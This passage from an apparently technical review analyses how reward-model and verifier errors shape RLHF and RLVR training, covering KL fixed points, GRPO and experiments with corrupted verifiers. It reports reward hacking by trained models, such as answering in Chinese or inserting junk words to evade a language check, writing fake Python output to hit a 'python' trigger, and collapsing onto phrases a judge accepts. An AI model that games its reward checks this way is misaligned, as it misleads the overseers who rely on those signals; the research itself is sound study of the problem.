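As β shrinks, π̂ concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward. If several tie, they keep the relative probabilities that π_ref gave them, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives for a general KL-regularised objective. With a pass/fail reward, the limit is π_ref restricted to the responses that pass, including any wrong answers that the checker accepts.

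In this limit only the response that the proxy scores highest matters, so lowering β can undo the damage from an error. Suppose the proxy scored C correctly at 0 and kept its small errors on A and B. A would then have both the highest proxy reward and the highest true reward, and lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the average true reward at the fixed point from 0.89 to 0.99. When the highest-scoring response is a bad one, the same change in β lowers the average true reward.

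A positive β prevents complete collapse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an unreliable answer checker and tracks the total probability of wrong answers. For every positive β there is exactly one fixed point, and the policy converges to it from any start. If the checker favours wrong answers on balance, training without a penalty drives their probability to 1. A tiny penalty keeps it below 1, but the fixed point can be arbitrarily close to 1. In the three-response example at β = 0.05, the policy answers correctly only about once in 400 attempts.

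### Proofs that training reaches the fixed point

A formula for the optimum does not guarantee that gradient steps will find it. Even for a single prompt, the objective is not concave in the parameters of a softmax policy, the kind used in the three-response example. The strongest results are for natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix and so corrects for how sensitively the policy responds to each parameter. With one parameter per response and exact averages, an update has the form

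π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η r̂(y)).

Each step closes a fraction ηβ of the remaining gap in every log-odds. With η = 1 and β = 0.05, 90 steps remove 99% of the gap. With η = 1/β, a single step removes all of it.

Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, proved this kind of convergence, called linear because the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, for problems with many successive actions. Their penalty rewards randomness instead of closeness to π_ref, but adding β log π_ref to the reward makes the two equivalent for a single prompt. They also allow errors in evaluating the policy. If every estimated action value is within δ of the correct one, then after t + 1 steps each log-probability is within

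(2/β) · [(1 − ηβ)ᵗ C₁ + C₂]

of its optimal value, where C₁ depends on the starting policy and

C₂ = [2δ/(1 − γ)] · [1 + γ/(ηβ)].

The discount factor γ weights the next step's value relative to the current reward. The learning rate can be at most (1 − γ)/β. Training shrinks the C₁ term to zero but does not remove the C₂ term.

RLHF usually scores each response once, so the simplest version treats the whole response as one action and sets γ = 0, which makes the floor 4δ/β. For a frozen reward with errors of at most δ, the formula for π̂ gives a tighter limit of 2δ/β. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 4, so some responses may be about e⁴ ≈ 55 times too likely or too unlikely.

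Treating each token as an action weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bound C₂ is 200δ at the largest allowed learning rate and 1,820δ at a tenth of that rate. RLHF normally does not discount later tokens, so γ = 1 and the bound is infinite.

Cen and colleagues also compared ordinary and natural policy gradient on a problem with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both methods reached the optimum, but natural policy gradient took a more direct path. Ordinary policy gradient can be far slower, and they cite a construction in which the number of steps it needs grows at least exponentially with the number of states.

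These results assume a separate parameter for each action in each state, which is impossible for a language model. Cayci, He and Srikant (2021), in *Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Linear Function Approximation*, let actions share parameters, with log-odds that are linear in fixed features. They prove convergence up to an error that depends on how well the features fit. One of their proofs requires a lower bound on every action's probability. The bound they derive is exp(−2R/β) divided by the number of actions, where R caps the size of each estimated update. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the exponential is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The proof is valid, but a run of realistic length would never sample an action that rare.

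Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, start from the reward side. They assume that even the best available reward function is wrong by up to ζ on some response. In each of T rounds, their algorithm refits the reward to all ratings so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and samples a response from the resulting exponential tilt. It then receives a fresh, noisy rating based on the true reward. With high probability, the total cost in J* over all rounds is at most of order

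(1/β) · [d · log(NT/p) + Tζ²],

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how hard they are to tell apart, and p is the allowed probability of failure. If d stays bounded, dividing by T makes the first term vanish and leaves a cost of order ζ²/β per round. This is the same dependence as in ε²/(2β), and it remains even though the algorithm keeps collecting correct ratings. Ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model gets no such ratings, so its error can be far larger than that of the best available reward function.

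For tasks with H successive steps, the floor in Hong and colleagues' bound grows to order H³ζ²/β. If each token of a 500-token response counts as a step, H³ is 125 million. Hong and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could reduce this factor. Their algorithm also needs the value of ζ in advance, or has to search over possible values.

### Neural policies trained for a limited time

Large language models break the assumptions of these proofs in several ways. The first is the objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and similar methods optimise substitutes that only approximate the KL-regularised objective. For group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the substitute has a different fixed point. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward,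 and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that its fixed point satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β),

where a(y) is the average normalised reward of response y, measured relative to the policy's own average. The exponential disappears because GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty has the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

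The division by the standard deviation matters more for reward errors. With two possible answers, fixed scores and large groups, the end point depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. The higher-scoring answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), provided π_ref gives it a nonzero probability. At β = 0.04, a default in one popular software library, this minimum is 99.8%. If two answers start out equally likely and the proxy overrates the wrong one just enough to put it ahead by 0.01, the exponential tilt at β = 0.04 would give the wrong answer a probability of 56%, but GRPO's fixed point gives it 99.96%. The bound ε²/(2β) therefore gives no guarantee under standard GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun find that correcting the KL estimate and dropping the division by the standard deviation restores a fixed point like RLHF's. Their analysis ignores GRPO's limit on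 update size, an omission they justify for small steps.

The second problem is that a network may be unable to represent π̂. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines pass/fail rewards, for which the ideal policy at small β keeps the full variety of passing responses. The paper argues that if the network cannot represent that policy, optimisation at small β pushes it towards policies that repeat a few passing responses. This is a qualitative prediction rather than a convergence theorem.

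Finally, runs stop after a limited number of noisy steps. At exact fixed points, lowering β never reduces the average proxy reward or the KL divergence from π_ref. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots one against the other at the end of real RLHF runs with different KL coefficients. The points do not form a steadily rising curve, which the paper attributes to considerable statistical noise in training. The exponential tilt is therefore a good guide to the direction in which the objective pushes a neural policy, but it does not reliably predict the final probability of a particular response.

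### Why an exact reward does not reproduce raters' preferences

Even a perfect reward model does not make the policy choose between responses as often as raters do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers y to y′ are exp(r*(y) − r*(y′)). The policy's odds at the fixed point are

[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · exp((r*(y) − r*(y′))/β).

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the trained policy's choices match the raters' preference rates for every pair of responses only if β = 1 and π_ref gives all responses the same probability. Suppose 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea. If π_ref is evenly split and β = 0.1, the trained policy picks coffee 99.98% of the time. If β = 1 but π_ref picks tea nine times out of ten, the trained policy picks coffee only 21% of the time. In the extreme case, which they call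 preference collapse, the policy practically ignores a minority's preference. Stopping training early can reduce the mismatch, but the optimum still does not match the raters' preferences.

This departure is separate from the harm caused by reward error, because it also occurs under π*. Whether it is a defect depends on the task. For a factual question, the designers want the right answer every time, even if a third of raters were fooled. For a matter of taste or opinion, they may want the policy to reflect the spread of views.

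In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually gave almost all the probability to one of two sampled responses, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length are a cause, since each added token generally lowers a response's probability.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for randomness, which in theory makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. Used alone, this reward made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the new objective no longer used π_ref to rule them out. A second version kept the KL penalty for responses that are implausible under π_ref. At β = 1, it reduced the divergence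 between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

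## Why does random error mostly slow training while systematic error changes the result?

Researchers can test the formulas for a wrong reward only on tasks where they know the true reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides such tasks. It replaces the reward model with a verifier, usually a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs generated code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers can take a verifier that is almost always right, corrupt its outputs by a rule they choose, train a model on the corrupted rewards, and evaluate that model with the original verifier.

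A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it passes, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it fails. Both can be high in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker had an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model verifier had an FNR of 16.2% and an FPR of 33.6%.

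### Random flips preserve the ranking

Suppose the verifier errs at random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. A response's average reward is then

E[r̂ | r*] = FPR + J · r*, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

J is Youden's index, which comes from the evaluation of diagnostic tests. It also equals TPR − FPR, where the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.2 and correct answers 0.9, so J is the difference, 0.7.

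When J is positive, correct answers still earn a higher average reward than wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant FPR, so the average update is J times the update from a perfect verifier. The flipped verdicts therefore bias the gradient by shrinking it, without changing its direction. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below 0 they favour wrong answers.

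A KL penalty makes random flips more costly, because they scale down the reward but not the penalty. The objective becomes

FPR + J · E[r*] − β · KL = FPR + J · (E[r*] − (β/J) · KL).

The flips therefore have the same effect on the optimum as raising the KL coefficient from β to β/J. For a prompt that π_ref answers correctly 20% of the time, with β = 0.1, a perfect verifier leads to 99.98% correct answers at the fixed point of the exponential tilt. Flipping 30% of the verdicts (J = 0.4) lowers this to 93%, and flipping 45% (J = 0.1) lowers it to 40%. Longer training does not recover the lost accuracy, but reducing β to Jβ would.

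Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a KL penalty in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. The penalty was probably not the only cause, because the runs also had a fixed length and no limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### How fast wrong answers disappear

GRPO adds a complication, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group after subtracting the mean. *Rate or Fate?*, the January 2026 analysis of unreliable answer checkers, works out the consequence. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer to some prompt. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, small steps and no KL penalty, p follows

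dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards, √(q(1 − q)), and q = 1 − FNR − J·p is the pass rate. One factor of p(1 − p) reflects how often right and wrong answers both appear for comparison, and the other reflects how far a softmax probability moves when its parameter changes. With several kinds of right and wrong answers, the right-hand side gains a positive factor that changes the speed but not the direction.

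Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, p falls towards 0; if J is negative, p rises towards 1; and if J is 0, p has no tendency to move. Random error that leaves J positive therefore affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

The paper tests this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each of the 10,239 training problems had tests, and the experimenters flipped the test verdicts independently at fixed rates. They trained the model five times per setting, for 1,410 steps each time, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

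| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The regime clearly changes at J = 0. The paper does not establish whether all runs with positive J end at the same accuracy, because the noisy runs were still well behind when training stopped.

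Its estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps is also too low for high accuracy. If its equation is solved with an FPR and FNR of 25% each, which gives J = 0.5, p takes 2.4 times as long to fall from 50% to 10% as it does with a perfect verifier, and 4.9 times as long to reach 1%. The delay grows because flipped rewards keep σ large. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as most answers become correct, and dividing by a small σ amplifies the few remaining contrasts between correct and incorrect answers.

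The same equation explains why two verifiers with J = 0.3 gave different results. False positives affect only wrong answers, so they add more variance while most answers are wrong. False negatives add more once most answers are right. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the equation makes the first updates 2.3 times as large with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. (The paper instead cites its formula for late training, which favours a verifier without false negatives and so points the wrong way.)

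*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found instead that false negatives did more harm than false positives. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The two results would be compatible if those models answered most of these easier problems correctly during training.

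The study also sampled more responses per prompt, but the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted, with sharply diminishing returns from the extra samples. It presents this as evidence against "rate, not fate". But extra samples mainly make each update less variable and do not restore the factor J/σ in the average update, so the equation still predicts a gap after a limited number of steps. Testing the claim about the end point would require many more steps.

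Even random flips with the same J can differ in how much they harm training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and scored each program by the fraction of its tests that it passed. In one condition, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to flip all the test results for its group of responses. A flip reverses the sign of every normalised reward in the group, so at a flip rate f each normalised reward averages 1 − 2f times its original value. The mean score stayed within 1 point of clean training up to a flip rate of 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, although the 95% interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

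Flipping individual responses or test results at a rate of 10% lowered the score more, by 2 to 3 points at the final check in two runs each, probably because of the normalisation. If all eight responses in a group are correct and one verdict flips, that response gets a normalised reward of −2.6 and the other seven get +0.4, although there was nothing to learn. Flipping the whole group doesn't create this difference between responses.

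### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random flips cannot be exploited, because nothing in a wrong response affects its chance of being marked correct, whereas systematic errors depend on the response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited problems of this kind and check every answer exactly, so the experimenters could track the true reward and both error rates throughout.

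They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. Both models started with about 20% correct answers. The experimenters then introduced one error pattern at a time:

- random false positives or random false negatives, at rates of 20% or 50%;
- rejection of correct answers that used a common marker for displayed formulas, or of those that lacked it;
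- acceptance of wrong answers within a certain relative error of the right one;
- acceptance of any response containing a certain word.

The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on 500 fresh problems.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
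| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the runs into three failure patterns. In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. Random errors and systematic false negatives usually had this effect, though OLMo3-7B still finished 13.5 points behind when trained with 50% random false negatives. In a *plateau*, accuracy improves and then stalls well below the clean level, as with approximate answers and "Certainly". In a *collapse*, accuracy falls, as with "python".

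Systematic false negatives did less harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't avoid the errors and learns nothing there.

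The patterns held over three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but they depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. But accepting approximate answers, which had caused only a plateau in the base models, made this model collapse at most of the thresholds.

### Why "Certainly" stalls training and "python" ruins it

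Under the "Certainly" trigger, the models opened with that word and then usually worked through the sum correctly. Under the "python" trigger, they wrote Python-like code and then made up its output, because they couldn't run code.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the share of responses that contain the trigger, a_T their accuracy, and a_N the accuracy of the rest. Then

proxy reward = s + (1 − s) · a_N,
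true reward = s · a_T + (1 − s) · a_N.

As s increases, the proxy reward changes at the rate 1 − a_N, which is positive as long as responses without the trigger sometimes fail. The true reward changes at the rate a_T − a_N. As s approaches 1, every response passes, so accuracy no longer affects the proxy reward. Training then stops at accuracy a_T, which is moderately high for "Certainly" and almost zero for "python".

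Egashira and colleagues measure the sign of this effect with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They score a sample of responses with the correct verifier, normalise the rewards within each group as GRPO does, and average the results over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger score above average.

They then trained OLMo3-7B separately on about 60 three-word triggers, each of which the untrained model used in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four examples show the pattern.

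| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus. Those with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start and little harm if they were rare. The calculation above suggests that this is because a rare trigger spreads slowly, and by the time it could become common, a_N may be so high that switching to it gains almost nothing. Because the experiment had one run per trigger, it establishes this tendency but not a precise threshold.

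The race also explains what happens when a trigger works only part of the time. If responses with "python" are always wrong but pass with probability c, their average reward is c, and ordinary responses earn more once their accuracy exceeds c. When Egashira and colleagues set c to 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen run began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was close to normal.

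### Why J at the start does not predict the end

*Rate or Fate?* concludes that a verifier with positive J leads to learning, while Egashira and colleagues find collapse with verifiers that start out almost perfect. The results differ because the policy can change the rate of systematic errors but not the rate of random ones. When the error is systematic, the false positive rate depends on how many wrong answers contain the trigger, which changes during training. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps.

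Measuring J continuously would not have been enough either. A verifier that accepts every response containing "python" never rejects a correct answer, so its TPR is always 100% and its J is never negative. Accuracy still collapsed, although by the sign rule it should have risen or stayed the same. The formula FPR + J·r* assumes that all wrong answers have the same average reward. Here some wrong answers always earned 1 and others always earned 0, and the policy moved towards the ones that earned 1.

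A verifier with a lower error rate can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues took the interval of accepted approximate answers and removed the half on one side of the truth. The resulting verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of responses, but training with it gave a worse result, especially for OLMo. If a model's estimates scatter around some value, they are most likely to land in a symmetric interval when that value is the truth, but in a one-sided interval when it is somewhat too high or too low.

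Using a correct verifier once every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed everything and contributed no gradient, so the models learned arithmetic only from the steps with the correct verifier.

Steady training is no evidence against such failures. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained a simulated one-legged robot with PPO and then added a fixed bias to its reward. The robot's true return fell while the policy kept updating without diverging. They caution that the experiment did not show strict convergence, because they measured only a rough indicator of update size.

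### How much error does training tolerate in practice?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the most striking claim of robustness in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on maths, and its accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% under correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flips applied to whole questions. Even if the same questions stayed flipped throughout training, their wording would not predict which ones were flipped, so the errors could average out across questions in a network that generalises.

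Two other findings weaken this evidence. In the same work, the model reached over 70% when it was rewarded for phrases such as "first, I need to", with no check of the answer, so much of the improvement did not depend on correct verdicts. The tolerance also did not extend to every model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the wider claim that wrong labels hardly matter. They re-examined a dataset that another group had used to show that models learn from entirely incorrect answer keys, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were correct. When they removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, it scored 8 to 10 points lower on several maths benchmarks than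 when trained on clean data, and about the same as when rewarded only for correct formatting.

This contamination does not affect the result of Lv and colleagues, who flipped rewards instead of using that dataset. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of deterministic verifiers. The wrong labels in their own experiment were systematic, and especially harmful because they came from the model's own mistakes, which it could easily reproduce. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. A correction designed for random noise did not help, even when given the true noise rates.

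Another experiment tested natural errors. In a sample of 600 database questions from the BIRD training set, 372 had faulty reference answers. Models trained on the original sample scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than models trained on a corrected version.

Natural errors do not always do this much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered comparison on MBPP, whose original tests consistently accept some wrong programs. One group of runs trained on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other on an extended set of about 105 per problem. Each group had five 400-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with no KL penalty.

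The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them were only 0.20 points behind on held-out problems. The one-sided 95% upper limit on this gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not grow significantly during training (14.5% in the first quarter, 15.2% in the last). A review of 2,821 such programs found that about 48% were wrong, while most of the others had failed because of faults in the extended tests or had run out of time.

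The policy did not learn to exploit these systematic errors. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and each weakness was specific to one problem. No two of 55 wrong programs in the largest cluster were the same. The policy could not pass many problems by learning a single habit, as it could with "python".

The result is reassuring only for small models and short runs. Training raised held-out accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been a substantial part of the gain. An exploratory analysis also found a gap of 1.6 points on held-out problems with weak tests, but five problems accounted for most of it.

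Another weakness of this literature is its reliance on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used one. In one of these studies, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The equation for p predicts no improvement from random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%.

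### From pass/fail verdicts to learned scores

The argument about random error also applies to continuous rewards. If the average proxy reward is a + k·r* for some constant a and some k > 0, the ranking stays the same, and the optimal policy is the one for r* with a KL coefficient of β/k. This covers a language model judge whose sampled verdicts average to such a linear function of r*. It gives little reassurance about a frozen reward model, which has practically no random noise in its scores.

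The account of triggers should also carry over, because it requires only that some easily learned habit reliably raises the score. Experiments with language model judges support this. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another study, experimenters planted eight biases in judges, and policies came to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

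Plesner and colleagues saw a milder failure when they replaced program execution with a language model that predicted which tests would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.87, close to the 0.90 of clean training. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, so this rate alone would not have distinguished them. The researchers did only one training run per judge and did not identify which errors caused the decline.

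Conditional advantage is harder to apply to a reward model because it requires the true reward of a sample of responses and a list of suspected triggers. Developers don't start with such a list, and a reward model may respond to length, tone and formatting at the same time, by varying amounts.

The plateau may not carry over to learned scores. A pass/fail verifier gives no response more than 1, so a wrong answer that passes never scores higher than a correct answer that passes, and the gradient disappears once every response passes. A learned score generally has no such ceiling. It can rank a wrong answer above every correct one, as in the example with responses A, B and C, and a policy that has learned one overrated habit can go on to learn a stronger version of it. GRPO's normalisation makes this worse by turning even a tiny gap in scores into a full-sized update.

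## Does reward error grow away from the training data, and what does that do to the end point?

The earlier bounds on the harm from a wrong reward assumed that the error stays within some limit for every response. But developers can measure the error only on responses they already have, most of which come from the reference policy or similar models.

### Covariate shift

Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs come from a different distribution than its training inputs, while the correct output for each input stays the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to RLHF. As developers collect more comparisons between π_ref's responses, the reward model approaches the best fit for those responses. Each policy update needs the best fit for the current policy's responses, and from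 the second update onwards this is generally a different function. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. If one did, it would be the best fit on any set of responses, and enough data from π_ref would identify it, provided π_ref gives every response some probability.

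For example, suppose the true reward depends on one feature z, such as the amount of detail in a response, measured in standard deviations from π_ref's average. Detail helps up to a point:

r* = z − z²/8.

Under π_ref, z follows the standard normal distribution N(0, 1). The reward model can represent only straight lines, and developers fit it by least squares to unlimited exact ratings. The fitted line has a slope of 1, because z and z² are uncorrelated under this distribution. If training moves the average of z to m, the best slope for the new responses is 1 − m/4. This reaches zero at m = 4 and is negative beyond that, but the frozen reward model still has a slope of 1. (A Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons would start with a slope slightly below 1.)

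An accuracy test on π_ref's responses would not reveal the problem. The fitted line ranks two responses wrongly only if their z values add up to more than 8, which happens in fewer than one in 100 million pairs from π_ref. The share of pairs ranked wrongly is 0.2% at m = 2, 50% at m = 4, and 99.8% at m = 6.

Ackermann and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulation. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy's true reward rose at first and then declined.

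### Measurements on shifted responses

Measurements on language models show that reward error often, but not always, grows as responses move away from the training data. In the most recent study, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze it. They measured the true accuracy of all 25,600 sampled responses with an answer key that was not used in training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no sign of growing error.

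The same judge did worse on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the untrained model mostly failed. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout, so the overconfidence came from the harder problems rather than from the policy learning to exploit the judge.

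This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a short test. In the main experiment, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 72% to 77%, so the policy may not have moved far from its starting point. Each reward was tested in a single training run, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) likewise finds that a change of task matters more than a change of policy. It tests a reward model that predicts whether a language model agent will complete a task, and measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). AUROC was about 0.86 for agents whose model was in the training data. For an unseen model, it was 0.795 after training on data from one other model and 0.835 after training on data from two. On unseen benchmarks, the reward model did no better than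 an encoder without this training, however many other benchmarks the training data covered.

But an unseen model is a mild test, because nobody had optimised it against the reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies trained on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On health questions from outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These runs combine both kinds of shift, since the policy and the questions changed together.

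In an early measurement, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts with KL penalties of different strengths, so some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Human judges preferred the lightly optimised policies' summaries to the starting model's. Under stronger optimisation, quality fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The straight-line reward model in the example does the same once m exceeds 4.

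Stiennon and colleagues also report that their later reward models agreed with human judges on 62% of comparisons between summaries from trained policies. This figure is harder to interpret because summaries from one well-trained policy may be so similar in quality that people disagree about them too. Low agreement therefore does not necessarily mean large reward errors. A clean test of whether error grows would need the rate at which people agree with each other on the same pairs.

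### Low training error does not guarantee a good policy

According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) showed that a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret when the distribution shifts. Regret is the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable one.

A single rare, overrated response, like the one in the earlier discussion of gradient bias, can cause this. Suppose its true reward is 0 and its proxy reward is 3, while both rewards are 1 for every other response. If π_ref produces the overrated response once in a million times, the root-mean-square error on π_ref's responses is only 0.003. But at β = 0.1, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of that response by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Its probability at the fixed point is 99.8%, and the average true reward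 falls from almost 1 to 0.002.

More data would help only slowly. The worthless response would appear in about one comparison in 500,000, so a dataset of 250,000 comparisons would probably not contain it.

How much can the error grow? Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an upper limit. The average error under the trained policy is at most

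√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution).

Here 1 + χ² is the average, over the old distribution, of the squared ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. This factor is large if the policy often produces responses that were rare in the training data. Tang and colleagues also show that it is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy's responses to them.

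This limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. If z moves from N(0, 1) to N(m, 1), the KL divergence is m²/2 and the factor √(1 + χ²) equals e^KL. At m = 4, or 8 nats, the factor is about 3,000. With the error z²/8 from the example, the limit is 645, while the actual average error is 2.1. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the average error cannot exceed 1. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, their limit reaches 1 once the policy has moved 2.3 nats in the normal example, and beyond that it adds no information. The limit bounds the worst case but doesn't predict the error of a particular reward model.

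### Where distance is a poor guide

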